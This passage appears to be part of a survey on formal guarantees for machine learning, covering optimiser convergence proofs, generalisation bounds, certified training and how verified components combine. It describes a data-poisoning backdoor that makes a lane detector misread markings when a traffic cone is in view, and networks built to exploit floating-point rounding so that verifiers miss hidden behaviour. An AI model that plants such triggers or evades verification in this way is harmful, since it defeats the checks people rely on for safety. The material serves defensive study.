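is never negative. This is the bracket from the argument above, with Adam's learning rate in place of ηₜ. For plain gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate the assumption holds. In Adam, vₜ falls again once a large gradient has passed, so the learning rate can rise and the bracket can be negative. Replacing the squared distance by D² is then no longer valid.

A theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap, so Reddi and colleagues also constructed a case in which Adam fails. The parameter x must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and −x at all other steps. With C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, which is lowest at x = −1, so an optimiser should move x towards −1.

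Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0, so that mₜ is just the current gradient, and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) = 0.1. The average of squares soon settles into a cycle of three values. If α is the step size, which barely changes within a late cycle, the moves are:

| Gradient | vₜ | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.207 | −1.047α | −3α |
| −1 | 1.721 | +0.762α | +α |
| −1 | 1.072 | +0.966α | +α |
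| Whole cycle | | +0.681α | −α |

Adam divides the large gradient by about 2.9, which leaves it hardly bigger than the small ones. Two small steps to the right then outweigh one step to the left, and x drifts to +1, the worst point in the range. At +1, the optimiser loses 2 more per cycle than it would at −1, so its average regret approaches 2/3 instead of zero.

Something similar could happen in real training if a few batches carry most of the useful information and produce large gradients. Reddi and colleagues report that people had observed Adam failing under such conditions. They also proved that a counterexample exists for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which the usual settings satisfy.

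### Repairs to the proof

Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest vₜ so far, so the learning rate can never rise. In a test with a gradient of 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, AMSGrad moved to the right answer, −1, while Adam moved to +1.

The proof for AMSGrad also had an error. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) showed that the proof treated some of the optimiser's settings as equal when they were not, and that the original proof for Adam had the same fault. They gave a new proof for AMSGrad. Two successive published proofs about a few lines of arithmetic were wrong, which is a good argument for having a machine check such proofs.

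Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the counterexample to every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂. Their gradients are 2 + δ, −1 and −1 in rotation, where δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. The same example is also a counterexample for several other optimisers, including AdamW and Muon. For Adam, the result also holds if each batch is drawn at random rather than in rotation.

A theorem that Adam's average regret does not vanish can be true while the regret is too small for an engineer to notice. In the paper's example, the average regret is 2δ/3. At β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the settings the paper quotes for GPT-3 and Llama 2, its formulas imply that x drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.003, which puts the average regret below 0.002. Adam's regret may be larger in other examples.

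It also matters whether the settings or the problem is chosen first. These counterexamples fix Adam's settings and then find losses on which it fails. Engineers start with a problem and then adjust the settings, and Heilman and Mohanty cite proofs that, for a given problem, suitable settings make Adam converge. Every choice of settings can fail on some problem even if every problem has settings that work. Anyone who writes a specification for an optimiser therefore has to say whether they want to rule out the first or guarantee the second. Practitioners have mostly kept using Adam, although AMSGrad has the better guarantee.

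### Losses that are not convex

The regret bounds for gradient descent and AMSGrad assume convex losses, so they do not apply to most neural networks. The proofs that fit Adam's settings to a given problem do not need convexity, but they show only that Adam gets close to points where the slope is zero, and the loss at such a point may be well above the lowest. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam and stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on random batches, fail with high probability to converge to the lowest possible loss when they train deep networks of ReLUs. A loss slightly above the lowest may be good enough, but the result rules out the obvious specification, which is that training reaches the lowest possible loss.

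*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* shows that training can be hard in the worst case even when the loss has no bad valleys in which it can get stuck. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs or small groups along the branches of a tree. A proof checked in Lean shows that, if such a network can represent the target, every local minimum with the smallest possible parameters is also a global minimum.

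Gradient descent nevertheless takes too long to learn some functions. Parity functions, which indicate whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd number of ones, are an example. Tree tensor networks can represent them, but gradient descent cannot learn all of them in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs. Training can stall at saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero but lower values lie nearby. For a parity function of n inputs, one of these saddles has order at least n/2. With 100 inputs, the loss near that saddle falls no faster than roughly the 50th power of the distance, so a move of 0.1 lowers it by something like 10⁻⁵⁰. A specification of training therefore needs to limit the number of steps as well as state the result training should reach.

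### Reinforcement learning in Lean

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Convergence proofs in this field have a poor record. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdrew one of its main results, another whose argument for a major result was not a proof, and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. He regards formal verification as the ultimate remedy for such errors.

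Zhang used Lean to prove that two classic algorithms converge. One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After every action it corrects one entry:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αₜ(r + γ maxᵦ q(s′, b) − q(s, a))

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, b ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose an entry is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the highest entry for the next state is 3. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If αₜ is 0.5, the entry moves halfway there, to 2.85.

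The theorem states that, with probability 1,

limₜ→∞ qₜ = q\*

where q\* is the table of true values under the best possible behaviour. The proof follows a measure φ of the distance between the current table and q\*. On average over the next random events, and apart from a complication that arises because successive states depend on one another, the distance satisfies

E[φₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 − C₁αₜ)φₜ + C₂αₜ²

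for some constants C₁ and C₂. The first term pulls the table towards q\* and the second is the effect of noise. The steps αₜ must add up to infinity, or the pull could stop short of the goal. Their squares must have a finite sum, or the noise might never die out. Steps of 1/(t + 2)^ν meet both conditions for any ν above ½ and up to 1. Zhang's main theorem covers values between ⅔ and 1, and he describes the narrower range as an artefact of the proof technique.

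The theorem also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the program chooses its actions by a fixed rule while it learns, and that under this rule it keeps returning to every combination of state and action. Modern systems usually improve their rule as they learn and store their estimates in a neural network. Zhang expects proofs for a changing rule to require major revisions to his framework. The theorem gives no limit on how long the table will take to become accurate.

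The other algorithm, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of a fixed way of behaving as a weighted sum of features. Zhang, who started with no knowledge of Lean, completed both proofs in three months of part-time work with help from language models. One equation about conditional averages, which he calls straightforward for a human, took about 1,000 lines to prove, a tenth of the project. In November 2025 he judged that language models could not yet do the work alone, mainly because they could not reliably turn informal theorems into precise formal ones.

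### A proof for very wide networks

For neural networks, Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a machine-checked theorem that the training error goes all the way to zero. The network has two layers and p neurons:

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ aⱼ tanh(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights aⱼ and wⱼ but not the biases bⱼ. Zhu describes it as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously down the slope of the loss instead of in separate steps.

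The toy detector shows the idea. Its output is wx, so for a photograph with x = 2 the output changes by 2 for each unit of w. If the loss is half the squared error, the error r = wx − y obeys

dr/dt = −4r

and shrinks as e^(−4t). With several training examples, the number 4 becomes a matrix K, called the neural tangent kernel. Each of its entries measures how much an adjustment that improves the output for one example also changes the output for another. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number, all the errors shrink exponentially.

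In the toy detector K never changes, because the output is linear in w. In a real network K changes as the parameters move, and the theorem has to show that it doesn't change much. A very wide network makes this possible because each neuron needs to move only slightly. The argument looks circular, since the neurons move little because the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly because the neurons move little. The proof breaks the circle by considering the first moment at which a neuron could move too far, and showing that this moment never comes. The result is

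‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights. Here r(t) lists the errors at time t, y lists the labels and λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the average starting matrix.

The theorem assumes that λ₀ is positive, which fails if, for example, two training inputs are identical. It also assumes that neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is always zero. The restrictive assumption is that the width grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of examples. For 16 examples with 8 numbers each, Zhu calculates that the network needs between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. Even at the lower figure, storing the weights as 32-bit numbers would take about 90 petabytes. For 32 examples, the width rises to at least 10¹⁶. Zhu acknowledges that the theorem belongs to "a regime of astronomically large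 widths" and that practical networks learn differently, by developing new features instead of staying close to their starting point.

Zhu's proof is more useful as a check on the theory. Writing it in Lean revealed that one step used a needlessly crude estimate of random variation. A sharper, well-known estimate reduces the width this step requires by a factor of 36 to 121 in numerical examples, but other steps still require the enormous widths. The version Zhu submitted for review also assumed a limit on how far each neuron moves, and the final version proves that limit.

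Rounding can undermine convergence theorems too. George and colleagues warn of this problem for proofs about real numbers in general. Zhang's theorem requires steps that shrink towards zero, but a 32-bit number just above 1 stays the same when a program adds less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to it. Small enough corrections therefore have no effect, and the table may stop changing before it reaches its limit.

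### From training error to error on new data

Zhu's theorem holds whatever the labels are. If someone assigned "obstacle" and "clear road" to the photographs by tossing a coin, a wide enough network would fit those labels just as surely. Low training error alone is therefore no evidence of learning, and a theorem about generalisation has to connect it with error on new examples.

The simplest such theorem applies when training can produce only finitely many models. Call the set of possible models H and their number |H|. Assume that all m training examples, and all future ones, are independent draws from the same source. For one model h chosen in advance, let L(h) be its error rate on that source and L̂(h) its error rate on the training examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, states that

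P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

This isn't enough, because training chooses the model after seeing the examples and may pick one that fits them by luck. The proof therefore requires every model in H to have a representative training error at the same time. The probability that at least one of them is misleading is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(some h in H has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2mε²)

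To keep this below δ, we need

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²)

With that many examples, the error rate on new data is within ε of the training error, with probability at least 1 − δ, for whichever model training returns. The argument doesn't depend on the optimiser, so the guarantee would hold even if the gradient routine had bugs, although the training error might then be high. Convergence complements generalisation because it would make the training error low, and the error on new data would then probably be low too.

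#### The number of examples

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can be in at most 2^32,000,000 states. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires

m ≥ (32,000,000 × ln 2 + ln 200)/0.0002 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹¹

independent examples. Someone who collected one photograph every second would need about 3,500 years. With a million photographs, the formula allows a difference of 3.3 between the two error rates, which says nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

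Testing a finished model requires far fewer examples. If engineers freeze the detector and test it on photographs not used in training, H contains a single model and the same formula gives about 26,500 examples. To choose the best of 1,000 frozen models, they need about 61,000. The bound for training covers every model the procedure could produce and needs no separate test data, but in this example it requires about four million times as many examples as testing one frozen model.

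*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* made this complaint about such bounds in 2015, calling the required samples "prohibitively large" and the usual assumption of independent data from a single source somewhat unrealistic. Successive frames from a car's camera are not independent, and the theorem doesn't apply to data from a different source, such as photographs from another country.

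The bound also cannot be combined with Zhu's theorem, because at ε = 0.01 it requires about 111,000 examples for each 32-bit parameter, whereas Zhu's network needs vastly more parameters than examples. Collecting more examples does not help, because it raises the width that Zhu's theorem requires. A theorem that covers both convergence and generalisation for such networks has to measure the set of possible models in some way other than counting them.

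#### Machine-checked bounds

Generalisation was among the first parts of learning theory that researchers formalised in proof assistants. Zhu cites Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart, who published verified generalisation guarantees in Coq in 2019. Such a proof removes doubts about the derivation, but it does not reduce the number of examples needed or show that the data are independent.

Counting also fails for the simplest learners if their parameters are real numbers. A decision stump classifies a number by comparing it with a single threshold, and there are infinitely many thresholds. In 2021, Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues published a Lean proof that stumps can still be learned from a limited number of examples.

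The argument works as follows. Suppose that a photograph shows an obstacle exactly when its contrast is at least c, and that the learner sets its threshold at the lowest contrast among the obstacles it has seen. The learned threshold is never below c, so the stump can only miss obstacles whose contrast lies between c and that threshold. Mark off a band just above c that contains a new photograph with probability ε. If any training photograph falls in the band, the stump's error rate is at most ε. All m photographs miss the band with probability

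(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm)

so m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε is enough. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 photographs. The number is small because the argument assumes that some threshold classifies every photograph correctly, which no camera system can count on. There is also a trap for the unwary. If many photographs have exactly the same contrast, no band may have probability exactly ε, and a formal proof has to treat that case separately.

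More recent work deals with larger infinite classes. According to Zhu, Sonoda and colleagues have formalised bounds based on Rademacher complexity in Lean, and another project, AI4SLT, has formalised the theory of how sample averages differ from true averages for many functions at once. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels:

Rad(H) = E[max over h in H of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

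Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the models also output +1 or −1. If models in H can match any labels on the m examples, the complexity is 1. If none of them does much better than chance, it is close to 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Rad(H) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. A very large network can have low complexity if its parameters stay within limits, for example close to their starting values. But a network that can fit random labels has a complexity of 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. A useful guarantee therefore requires a proof that training stays within a smaller class of models. Zhu notes that the existing Lean libraries on generalisation do not cover his convergence argument, so combining the two in one machine-checked theorem remains to be done.

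### Training on altered data

Generalisation bounds assume that all the examples come from the intended source. An attacker who can add or change some of them breaks this assumption. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which altering 1% of the training data was enough to cause misclassifications the attacker had chosen. In one such attack, a lane-detection system learned to misread the road markings whenever a traffic cone was in view. It worked normally otherwise, so tests on roads without cones would not reveal the fault.

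Certified training asks which models could have resulted if someone had altered the data within stated limits. In symbols, let 𝒟 be all the data sets an attacker could produce and Train(D) the parameters that result from training on D. The aim is to compute a set Θ such that

Train(D) ∈ Θ for every D in 𝒟

If every parameter setting in Θ gives the same answer for a particular input, no permitted attack could have changed that answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes sound bounds of this kind for training with stochastic gradient descent or Adam when an attacker can arbitrarily change a limited number of examples and labels.

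#### How the enclosure grows

The toy detector shows how this works and where it becomes difficult. Suppose each batch contains 100 photographs like the earlier one, with x = 2 and y = 1, and an attacker may replace one of them with anything. A strange enough photograph could produce an enormous gradient, so the training procedure clips every photograph's gradient to the range from −4 to 4. An unaltered photograph has the gradient 8w − 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step is

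w ← w − 0.1 × [0.99(8w − 4) + 0.01g]

where the attacker chooses g between −4 and 4. Collecting the terms gives

w ← 0.208w + 0.396 − 0.001g

The attacker can therefore shift w by at most 0.004 in one step, and each later step shrinks that shift to about a fifth of its size. Starting from w = 0.2, the range of reachable values settles at 0.5 ± 0.005, and the detector's score of 2w then stays between 0.99 and 1.01. If a score above 0.5 means "obstacle", no attack of this kind can make the trained detector miss the obstacle.

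A computer that applies interval bound propagation to the first formula reaches a different conclusion. It finds the range of w, then the range of the gradient, and subtracts one from the other as if they were unrelated. But a large w always comes with a large gradient that pulls it back. Ignoring this connection, the computer multiplies the width of its range by 1.792 at each step and adds 0.008:

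| Step | True width of the range | Width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.177 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.589 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 1.064 |

After six steps, the enclosure is still narrow enough to prove that the detector reports the obstacle. After seven, it includes values of w below 0.25, for which the score is under 0.5, so the proof fails. The enclosure is sound at every step because it contains all the reachable values, but it becomes too wide to be useful after only seven steps, and real training runs take many thousands.

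The same problem made plain intervals fail on the two-neuron network, and the remedy is similar. Sosnin and colleagues replace intervals with mixed-integer programming, which tracks more of the connections between quantities and gives tighter bounds, but takes more computation. They note that earlier work with a similar method had analysed only a single training step.

#### Privacy, deletion and voting

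The same enclosure can serve other purposes. If Θ covers every model that could result from leaving out one person's data, an answer that is the same throughout Θ would not have changed without that person. Sosnin and colleagues use this to certify "unlearning", the removal of someone's data from a model. They also connect it with differential privacy, which requires a randomised procedure M to satisfy

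P(M(A) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(B) ∈ S) + δ

for any two data sets A and B that differ in one entry and any set S of results. Here ε limits how much the procedure reveals about one person, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. Because this must hold for every pair of data sets, private procedures often add more random noise than a particular data set needs. An enclosure computed for the actual data can show that an answer is stable and needs less noise.

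Engineers can use voting to certify a result without following the training steps. They split the data into 100 separate parts, train a detector on each and let the detectors vote. An altered photograph affects only the part that contains it, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 detectors report an obstacle and 30 do not, an attacker who alters 19 photographs cannot reverse the result. This guarantee holds for any optimiser and any number of training steps. However, the engineers have to train and run 100 models, each of which learns from only a hundredth of the data.

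All these certificates compare the model with others that training could have produced from nearly the same data. If the original training data contains hardly any pedestrians in dark coats, a detector trained on it may miss them, and so may every other detector it is compared with.

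## Do guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole?

A carmaker that followed all four approaches would have a proof that the learning code is correct, a theorem about training, a proof that the trained detector is robust, and a proof that the car stops in time if the detector does its job. These proofs combine into a guarantee about the car only if, for each assumption in one proof, a neighbouring part guarantees it or engineers have established it in another way. The guarantee and the assumption must also refer to the same quantity. The assume-guarantee rule includes both conditions, because it requires the detector to guarantee exactly the property that the rest of the vehicle assumes.

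Makers of aircraft software already combine proofs like this. Urban and Miné describe how three of the tools used in this industry depend on one another. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their contracts, but it assumes that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée proves that assumption by analysing the whole program. CompCert also needs Astrée's result, because CompCert guarantees a faithful translation only for programs without undefined behaviour (operations for which the C standard prescribes no result). CompCert's theorem then extends the other two tools' results about the C program to the binary code that runs on the aircraft. Without Astrée, the theorems behind Frama-C and CompCert would still be true, but nobody would know whether they applied to this program.

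The tools fit together because all three describe a C program by the rules of C. Proofs about a detector and proofs about a vehicle have no such common language, since those about the detector usually concern pixels or single images and those about the vehicle concern distances over time.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose the detector misses an obstacle in one frame in 1,000, and the braking system fails only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses all of a given ten frames is

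(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

Suppose the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either all ten frames or none. This would happen if one pedestrian in 1,000 wore a coat that the detector never recognised. The chance of missing all ten frames is then 10⁻³. Over a million encounters with obstacles, we would expect about 1,000 braking failures in the correlated case and none in the independent one.

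Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. If a miss follows a miss with probability p, the chance of ten in a row is 10⁻³ × p⁹:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all of a given ten frames |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 10⁻³ |

The detector's accuracy is 99.9% in every row, and engineers who tested it on single photographs in random order could not tell the rows apart. From the accuracy alone, they can conclude only that the chance of missing all ten frames is at most 10⁻³, because this cannot happen more often than missing the first frame. For a tighter bound, they need a guarantee about sequences of frames, such as a limit on how often the detector misses ten in a row. The TaxiNet analysis had the same problem when it pooled bright and dark pictures.

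Adding a second detector helps only if the two rarely fail together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their errors will differ. The experiment found a substantial number of correlated errors. In their own tests, however, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they suggest this is because compilers differ a great deal in how they represent programs internally. Two detectors trained on the same photographs may well differ less, so their designers would have to measure how often both miss the same pedestrian.

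### The evidence from seL4 and CompCert

The best evidence that guarantees about parts can combine into a guarantee about the whole comes from conventional software. The seL4 kernel, one of the verified components that withstood the HACMS attack, has many functions that share memory, and its developers proved that the whole kernel meets one specification. But a proof about C code depends on the compiler being correct, and Yang and colleagues name seL4 as a project that a faulty compiler could undermine.

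CompCert, which addresses this weakness, translates a program in a series of passes, each of which produces a version closer to machine code. Its developers proved that each verified pass preserves the program's meaning. The output language of one pass is the input language of the next, so the separate proofs combine into a single theorem about the whole series.

Yang and colleagues tested this result with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs with only one correct meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code for some valid program without warning.

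CompCert's errors were all outside its verified passes. One involved the expression

−1 <= (1 && x)

The bracket equals 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert returned 0, as a compiler would if it treated −1 as a very large positive number. The mistake was in the unverified front end, the part that first reads the C program, so the verified passes correctly translated the wrong program. Yang and colleagues found five more errors like this one, and CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

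Two other bugs came from a gap in the specification. On PowerPC processors, CompCert could generate an instruction containing the number −44,432, although the field for that number has 16 bits and cannot hold anything below −32,768. CompCert's developers left this limit out of their formal description of the processor because they expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range numbers, which it did.

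Yang and colleagues tested the verified passes for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors. The same kind of testing had exposed errors in each commercial compiler within hours. This contrast is strong evidence that the proofs worked and combined as intended, though random tests can't prove that no errors remain.

### Bugs around verified code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages are lost or a server crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to program correctly. The developers of the prototypes had proved their protocol code correct by machine. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested the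 systems, spending more than eight months on a search that specifically included protocol bugs. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | A duplicated network message overwrites newer data |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashes, the build tool accepts any program |
| Specification | 2 | A server may execute the same request twice |
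| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The duplicated message shows how a true theorem can fail to protect users. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer used UDP, a simple internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder messages. The proof was correct, but it applied only to reliable networks.

Another bug lost data if Verdi's server crashed while replacing a snapshot of its state. The server saved a new snapshot after every 1,000 events, but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk. A third bug crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

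Fonseca and colleagues exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by disabling the code that stops the server from executing a request twice. They changed only seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If a request transferred money, the altered server could transfer it twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had already known their definition of correctness did not rule out duplicate execution. An engineer building a payment system on IronFleet could easily have assumed that it did.

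These results support verification of the parts. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three prototypes, had no bugs in its shim layer.

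The bugs also occurred in a small part of the code. The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, far fewer than the operating system and the core of the verifier, whose correctness the proofs also depend on. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the tests repeats and reorders network messages.

A braking car would have similar connecting code between its camera and its detector. Suppose the detector was trained on images that store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, but the camera's software delivers blue first. Every proof about the detector would still hold, but the detector would receive images unlike any in its training data.

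### Near-collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

False assumptions caused many of the failures in the distributed systems. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu have a different weakness. The properties that Reluplex proved about them are true but do not guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions, because each property covers only a single decision and the system issues a new advisory every second.

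*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the closed loop. It makes the problem as easy as possible for the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter begins with the two aircraft farther apart than the system's range of 60,760 feet. The system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally at the same height, which counts as a near-collision.

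#### Working backwards from the near-collision

Bak and Tran first changed the system so that it rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each relevant one instead of analysing its layers, and the network's size and design hardly matter.

They divided the possible near-collisions into groups, using a coarse grid at first:

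4 positions × 11 own speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 kinds of vertical motion = 1,267,200 groups

For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to check whether they would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision. If so, they went back another second. If such a path reaches more than 60,760 feet, an encounter that starts normally can end in a near-collision. If every path ends before that distance, the rounded system is safe.

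The program usually found a failure in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused these failures, so Bak and Tran replayed the same starting conditions with the original networks, and the aircraft again came too close. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind. The slower aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system orders a turn back into it. In another, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle that represents its direction jumps from −π to π, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

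#### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the failures Bak and Tran describe involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they next tried to prove that the system is safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They succeeded with a finer grid, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the rounded system and checks the distance once a second. The original system fails at 964 feet per second, just below that speed range. Bak and Tran suggest that a version with rounding built in could be attractive for certification, because it would behave like a large table.

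Random simulation is a weak substitute for this analysis. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 failures per 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant height, and fewer than one per 15 million when the height difference was changing.

These networks come from an early prototype, so the failures are not evidence about the ACAS Xu system that aircraft use. The failures also do not contradict the assume-guarantee rule, because nobody had proved that the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked were enough to keep aircraft apart. If engineers had started from the 500-foot requirement and worked out what the networks must do to meet it, they would have arrived at properties of whole sequences of advisories.

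### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks concern real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits. Just above 2⁵³ there is room only for even whole numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

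(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order can change with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together. A proof about a network in real arithmetic and a proof about a vehicle that uses the deployed network therefore refer to slightly different functions. Certigrad has the same gap, since it assumes exact arithmetic and relies on an unverified matrix library.

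#### Attacks on certified images

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in a verified network. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to decide exactly whether a network is robust at a given image. They reduced the brightness of each of 64 certified images until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer. Finally, they made random changes of at most two ten-millionths of the brightness range until the running network gave a wrong answer.

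The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across five implementations of the same network operations. In each success, the network gave a wrong answer that the verifier had ruled out. The attack worked most often, in 32 of 64 cases, on an implementation that gains speed by using a method with larger rounding errors.

The attack depends on images at the limit of what the verifier will certify. Errors this small would not change the answer for an image with a larger margin. CROWN, a looser verifier, certified 29 of the 32 handwritten digits in their original form but none of the darkened versions, so the attack could not fool it. Jia and Rinard did fool CROWN with a network they designed for the purpose.

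To allow for rounding errors, engineers might verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this remedy because no theorem gives the size of the margin needed, and an attacker who supplies the network can magnify its rounding errors.

#### Networks that react to their hardware

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the computer that runs them. To a network that recognises handwritten digits they added a neuron that computes a sum such as

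1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

with 512 ones. Added from left to right, the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, each 1 disappears in the rounding and the result is 0. Other added neurons respond to the 0 by making the network give wrong answers.

A simpler version detects whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with one format and 0.11% with the other. Another version, running on a graphics processor, failed when given one image at a time but worked normally when given ten.

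Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a method used in the tool that won the recent competitions. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the version that reacts to the number format and in the version with 512 ones. The version with 512 ones exposed this flaw in the verifiers but gave no wrong answers in the experiment, because none of the computers added the ones in an order that triggered them.

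An ordinary network contains no such neurons, so the experiment is most relevant to buyers who don't trust their supplier. But Szász and colleagues also prove more generally that if a computer may add numbers in any order, interval bounds computed in one order will miss some possible results for some sums. If the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules, the bounds hold for the deployed network. Matching these requires detailed knowledge of the hardware and software.

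Engineers can also avoid the problem by using whole numbers, which add up to the same sum in any order unless it becomes too large to store. Jia and Rinard recommend a version of this in which the network's weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, but they note that researchers have studied training such networks much less.

Makers of conventional aircraft software use an analyser called Fluctuat to assess rounding errors in control programs. Industry work on machine learning has not always included this kind of assessment. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) reports the work of a certification group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways. The group acknowledged concerns about floating-point arithmetic and response times but did not specifically address how engineers implement a trained model.

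### Settling the question for a particular system

No general theorem can establish that every collection of verified parts is safe, but engineers can answer the question for one system. They would list the assumptions in every proof and record what supports each of them. For the braking car, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Possible support |
|---|---|
| The detector almost never misses ten frames in a row | Tests on many separate encounters |
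| The detector runs with the arithmetic described in its proof | Whole-number arithmetic, or a fixed order of additions |
| The camera delivers images in the expected format | Tests of the connecting software |
| The road provides the stated grip | Wheel sensors that check it during the drive |

An assumption with no support is a gap in the guarantee, even if every proof is correct.

The row about the detector is expensive to support. Suppose engineers want to show that it misses ten frames in a row in fewer than one encounter in a million. If the true rate were p, the chance of n encounters without such a failure would be

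(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate per encounter is below p takes at least about 3/p encounters without a failure, or three million when p is one in a million. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one frame in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 independent frames without a miss. The encounters must also be representative of the roads where people will drive the car.

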